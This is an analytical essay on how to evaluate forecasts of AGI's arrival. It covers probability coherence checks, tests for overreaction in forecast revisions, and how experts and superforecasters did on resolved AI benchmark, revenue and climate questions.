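Some mistakes can be found before the outcome is known because the forecasts contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 20% chance by the end of 2035. An arrival by 2030 is also an arrival by 2035, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. Replacing both numbers with 25% would give the forecaster a better total Brier score whatever happened.

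| AGI arrives | Total for 30% and 20% | Total for 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| by the end of 2030 | 1.130 | 1.125 |
| from 2031 to 2035 | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| later or never | 0.130 | 0.125 |

Since the improvement is certain, a scorer can deduct points today. Manifold's prices for AGI before 2038 and before 2039 had a small error of this kind.

Other checks compare different events. A system that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks can also match ordinary people at them, so a forecaster shouldn't expect it sooner than a system that matches ordinary people. Conditional forecasts must also be consistent with the overall forecast. If someone gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance, their overall chance of AGI by 2030 should be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. If they give 35% instead, at least one of the four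 numbers is wrong, though the check can't show which.

These checks are fairest when one person answers all the questions. AI Impacts' dates for HLMI and FAOL look incoherent, but different respondents answered the two questions, so perhaps no individual contradicted themselves. The same is true of Metaculus medians, because a different group forecasts each question. A forecaster can also pass every check and still be badly wrong. A and B are both coherent, but at most one can be close to the right probability.

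### Whether the revisions make sense

The last method examines how a forecast changes over time. If a forecaster expects next month's evidence to raise their probability on average, they should raise it now. A rational forecaster's probability today therefore equals the probability they expect, on average, to hold later.

Upward and downward moves need not be equally likely. A gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, including a 12.5% chance that it arrives in 2027. Its arrival that year would raise the probability to 100%, while the 87.5% chance that it doesn't arrive would lower the probability to 42.9%. The weighted average is still 50%. While AGI hasn't arrived, a sensible forecaster's probability should therefore usually fall in a series of small steps.

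Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the same principle to test whether revisions are too large. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so revisions are too large if movement exceeds that fall on average.

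For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50%, then goes to 100% or zero depending on the second coin. Either way, the movement is 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The first coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

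A single series of forecasts can fail the test only by moving far more than expected, not by moving too little, because in some situations a rational forecaster would take tiny steps. For a series that starts at 50%, the expected total movement is 0.25, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. Their simulations suggest that the true limit is closer to 1.31.

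The test is much stronger with many series. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Overreacting to news and forgetting earlier evidence both produce this pattern. Prices on a large sports betting exchange nearly passed the test after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

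In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus's general question was April 2030. In October 2025 it was October 2033, and by December 2026 it was back at April 2030. The median alone can't establish that the crowd overreacted and then corrected itself, although it looks that way.

One reason is that the rule about averages applies to probabilities and means, not to medians. The forecaster with ten tickets starts with a median of 2032. There is a 30% chance that AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, and a 70% chance that the median moves to 2038. The average of these results is about 2035, so even a rational forecaster should expect their median to shift later by about three years. Their mean starts at 2042, and the average of its possible later values is also 2042.

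We also can't interpret a change of three and a half years without knowing the spread of the forecast. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if we don't know how uncertain a forecaster was, any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be the likely result of rational updating. Under rational updating, the expected sum of squared changes in the mean equals the fall in variance. Metaculus forecasters were extremely uncertain. The 1.7% probability they put on dates after 2199 was enough by itself to make the variance several hundred square years, while the squares of two 3.5-year changes add up to about 25.

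A fairer test converts the medians into the probability of one fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030. Linear interpolation between the published quartiles gives about 52% in February 2025, 37% in June 2026, when the median was still in 2033, and 51% in the next full reading. The movement is 0.15² + 0.14², or about 0.04. Uncertainty hardly changed, so the crowd moved without any apparent learning, and a forecaster who did the same on question after question would fail the test. But in a single series, it would take about fifty such falls and recoveries to exceed the limit of 2.07.

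The Metaculus forecast may have moved because different people were forecasting by the end, rather than because anyone changed their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* avoids this problem by tracking named individuals, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose dates also moved later and then earlier. Turnover is therefore unlikely to explain the whole swing on Metaculus, though two people who work together are a very small sample. Settling this would require the full curves of people who kept forecasting throughout, on this and many other questions.

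## What resolved forecasts say about the open ones

Most forecasts of AGI's date are still open, but many of the same forecasters have also predicted results that were due sooner, such as test scores and company revenues. If the forecasters who predicted those results best shared a view about AGI, readers would have a good reason to trust it.

### A tournament from before ChatGPT

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which now runs LEAP, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and revised their forecasts in teams over four stages. The institute gave prizes for accurate short-term forecasts and for persuasive arguments. For long-term questions, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts.

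The institute's main report on the tournament lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The difference hardly matters here, because far fewer people answered the questions about AGI.

One of those questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given date that AGI exists. This was panel-judged resolution with Bostrom as the only panelist. The table gives each group's median probability.

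| Group | People who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The last row deserves little weight, since the median of five answers is one person's answer. The spread of the AI experts' answers to this question also tripled over the tournament, despite discussion, while the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 42%.

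Another question asked when "advanced AI" would arrive. Its criteria resembled those of Metaculus's general question, but with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. On the day the tournament closed, the median on Metaculus's own question was 2040, 20 years earlier than the superforecasters', even though that question required the AI to build the car.

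The answers to a follow-up survey, which offered no prizes, cast doubt on how firmly anyone held these views. Superforecasters and experts estimated the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. They also estimated the chance of such a year by 2100, in a question that didn't mention AI. The second question allowed 30 more years for the same event, but the superforecasters' median fell from 3.8% to 3%, and the experts' fell from 16% to 10%. If the same people answered both questions, as the equal numbers of answers suggest, some of them must have contradicted themselves, because a median can't fall unless at least one person's answer does.

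Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he dealt with only a small share of the participants. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype.

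### How the near forecasts did

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three are about the best scores on MATH, which has competition problems; QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long passages; and MMLU, the knowledge test from Metaculus's general question.

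| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. On the Olympiad question, even the experts gave about the same probability as Paul Christiano did in the bet he lost.

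Dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters' gives odds of between 2.2 and 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favor on each question. The combined odds would be about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent, but they aren't. One burst of progress in language models produced all four, so how well someone did on every question would have depended on whether they had foreseen it. If the four results amount to a single surprise, the combined odds are no better than about 4 to 1.

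The climate questions are a further reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. Perhaps they understood AI better, but the results would be the same if experts generally expect a lot from the technology they work on.

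Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The forecasters look less accurate when compared with two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that assumes the current trend will continue. Individual participants beat neither. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend formula. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both formulas. Neither formula helps much with AGI, because a forecast of no change will be right every year until AGI arrives,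 and extending a trend requires a measure of AGI that everyone accepts.

The institute also compared forecasters' short-range accuracy with their beliefs about risks by 2100, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero.

Some views of the long-range risks may still be better than others. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If worried and unworried people make similar forecasts for the next three years, the outcomes of those years can't show which group is right about 2100.

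The next large batch of questions, including the one about Bostrom, resolves in 2030. If Bostrom says by then that AGI exists, the result will favor the AI experts' 9% forecast over the superforecasters' 1% by 9 to 1. If not, it will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited the tournament's 421 forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and asked them to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025. They followed AI closely, but most didn't work on it. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, far sooner than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

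| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
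| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except the one for Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on it.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. The median forecast before o3 was about 30% below the final result, and the median after it was about 10% too high.

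The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, predicting roughly half of what the companies achieved. The survey started from an outdated figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than a quarter of the gap. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

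Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which respondents had given only a 30% chance. Many had doubted that a model could give beginners meaningful help with such weapons.

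Some respondents gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. For revenue, 58% did. These percentages are weaker evidence about calibration than they seem, because all the ranges for one question are judged against the same outcome.

Epoch AI then compared the people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores but was no more accurate. Its mean accuracy score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, against 0.059 for the second group, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

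The survey included hardly any people who expected HLMI very late, so the comparison provides little evidence about them. Someone who expected HLMI in 2035 was in the "later" group. The survey does suggest that people who follow AI closely can predict benchmark scores a year ahead, whether they expect HLMI in four years or in ten.

### LEAP's near questions so far

On most of LEAP's own short-range questions that have a known answer or an early result, the panelists' forecasts were too low. The FrontierMath forecast in the table is from the panel's first surveys, in 2025. Todd, who joined the panel that August, supplies the later results for FrontierMath, work and revenue.

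| Question | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | experts: 14% in 2026 | at least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
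| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time-horizon forecast was out of date before the survey closed. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by December would require doubling about every seven months, while Daniel Kokotajlo was already assuming a doubling time of four months. Three days before the survey closed, METR's test of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model put the horizon most of the way from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

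The programming result looks worse for the experts than it was. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached the score that the expert expected in 2030. But a reader pointed out in reply that the set had only 15 problems. A score of 14% is about two problems and 33% is five, so solving just three more put a model several years ahead of the experts' forecast. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.

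No full scoring of LEAP's panelists is known. The institute has commented on particular misses and says it looks forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters and learning what else they believe. For now, the most useful comparison is Todd's from October 2026, which ranked AI experts ahead of superforecasters and the public.

Todd compared medians and results by eye, without a scoring rule, and the order of the groups isn't the same on every question. For the time horizon at the end of 2026, superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and experts 3.4, but superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours two years sooner than experts did. Superforecasters may have learned from their earlier mistakes. In 2022, they gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2050. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave it an implied 40% chance by 2047, though the definition and many of the forecasters were different.

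Todd also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025. He says he couldn't tell whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as equal to one from 10% to 12%, but when progress is exponential, it is more like one from 10% to 20%. His revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may instead be too high.

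As that last forecast illustrates, any count of LEAP's results made before the deadlines will include more underestimates than overestimates, even if the two are equally common. If panelists expect 3.4 hours by December and a model reaches four hours in June, their forecast is already known to be too low. If they expect 20 hours, nobody can show that they were too high until the year ends. The questions due at the end of 2025 don't have this bias. LEAP's panelists were modestly too low on the share of work done with AI. AI Digest's respondents were too low on three benchmarks and revenue, nearly exact on FrontierMath, and too high on SWE-bench Verified.

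Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect of AI on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

### From test scores to AGI

A crude correction would adjust the AGI dates by the size of these errors. LEAP's experts thought AI would take more than five years to reach 75% on FrontierMath, and it took about one. If they have overestimated the wait for AGI by the same factor of five, their conditional median would move from 2050 to 2031.

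Other questions would give quite different corrections. AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, so a correction from their results might be close to zero. Progress has been somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, so a correction would move its dates later. Someone could therefore get the AGI date they want by choosing which questions to use, such as mathematics for an early date or employment for a late one.

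People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters made nearly the same forecasts of the three test scores for 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten, yet the experts gave AGI by 2050 more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Epoch AI describes a similar disagreement between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to how close AI is to doing everything people do, so his later dates don't depend on slower benchmark progress. Rising scores can't settle that disagreement because both sides expected them.

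Ordinary tasks are a better test, but their results are harder to interpret. *Hurtling through 2026* checks predictions about what AI would be able to do this year, including whether it could organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. AI seems able to do each part of the job, which includes finding a date, sending invitations, tracking replies, and ordering enough food and a suitable cake within a budget. But people don't seem to be using it to run whole parties. It might fail partway through, or few parents may have tried. In the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, a system that its developers had tuned for the game won six of ten runs at the easiest setting and none of 21 at a slightly harder one, well short of a top player with 50 hours of practice.

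There are also fewer independent misses than there seem to be. In a post that the journalist Kelsey Piper helped to write, several measures of surprise indicated that machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people had failed to foresee the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023. An Open Philanthropy analysis of Metaculus's AI forecasts also found that forecasters in a tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks. These people were all watching the same technology, so their shared mistake is much closer to one observation than to a dozen.

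Forecasters may not repeat an error they all made in one fast period during the next. Those who learn from it will raise their forecasts, and progress could slow just as they do. Earlier forecasts also didn't all err in the same direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall. But AI's later results in mathematics came decades earlier than the 2023 and 2024 respondents expected.

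The resolved questions come mostly from the part of AI that is easiest to measure, which is also the part that developers find easiest to improve. To be scored by 2025, a question from 2022 had to be about something that might change within three years and that somebody would measure. Test scores fit that description much better than whether an AI can take over a job it has never seen or keep learning for years, because there was no number to forecast for those abilities.

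This evidence still matters for anyone whose late date for AGI depended on slow progress in mathematics or programming. They have lost that reason and should move the date earlier. The evidence is much less relevant to dates that depend on robots or on learning from experience. Anyone who gave the Olympiad result a 2% chance also has a reason to be less certain about other things that seem far off.

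### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Near-term forecasts are often well calibrated in aggregate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased. The forecasts looked hours to years ahead, which is still short compared with how long many people expect AGI to take.

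There is little evidence for longer periods. Muehlhauser, who tracked down the early AI predictions, also looked for studies of forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that we can learn surprisingly little from them. Old forecasts were often too vague to grade, few included probabilities, and hardly anyone had compared them with a simple baseline.

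The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the organizers of the 2022 tournament, had earlier found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell toward chance about five years out. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that rarely change, to make success more likely, and scored experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over longer periods for borders than for nuclear weapons.

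It isn't clear whether forecasting AGI is more like forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons or changes to borders. Building a nuclear weapon takes years of visible preparation, and an AI company's chips and power stations are visible too. But other countries have already built nuclear weapons and the requirements are well known, which isn't true of AGI. In the 2022 tournament, experts had no overall advantage over superforecasters even three years ahead, which makes the record on borders the more worrying comparison.

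The record of technology forecasts is slightly more encouraging. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. When Richard Albright reviewed the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), judges found that fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Albright attributed the higher rate to long, steady trends in the cost and power of the underlying hardware. AI depends on similar trends, but Hans Moravec's forecast of human-level AI also relied on them, and it failed.

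A broader review by Fye and colleagues, *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), found that forecasts were less accurate for more distant dates and that quantitative methods predicted the timing of events better than expert opinion did. Events came later than forecast about as often as they came earlier, so even after a run of AI advances that arrived early, the next one could arrive late.

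*Overreaction and Forecast Horizon* (Halperin and Mazlish, 2025) studied average economic expectations in 89 countries going back to 1989, for periods of up to ten years ahead. The further ahead the forecasts were, the more they overreacted to news. If AGI forecasters do the same, some of the dates they brought forward so much in November 2026 will have to move later again. Todd made the opposite mistake in 2025, giving too little weight to the faster trend.
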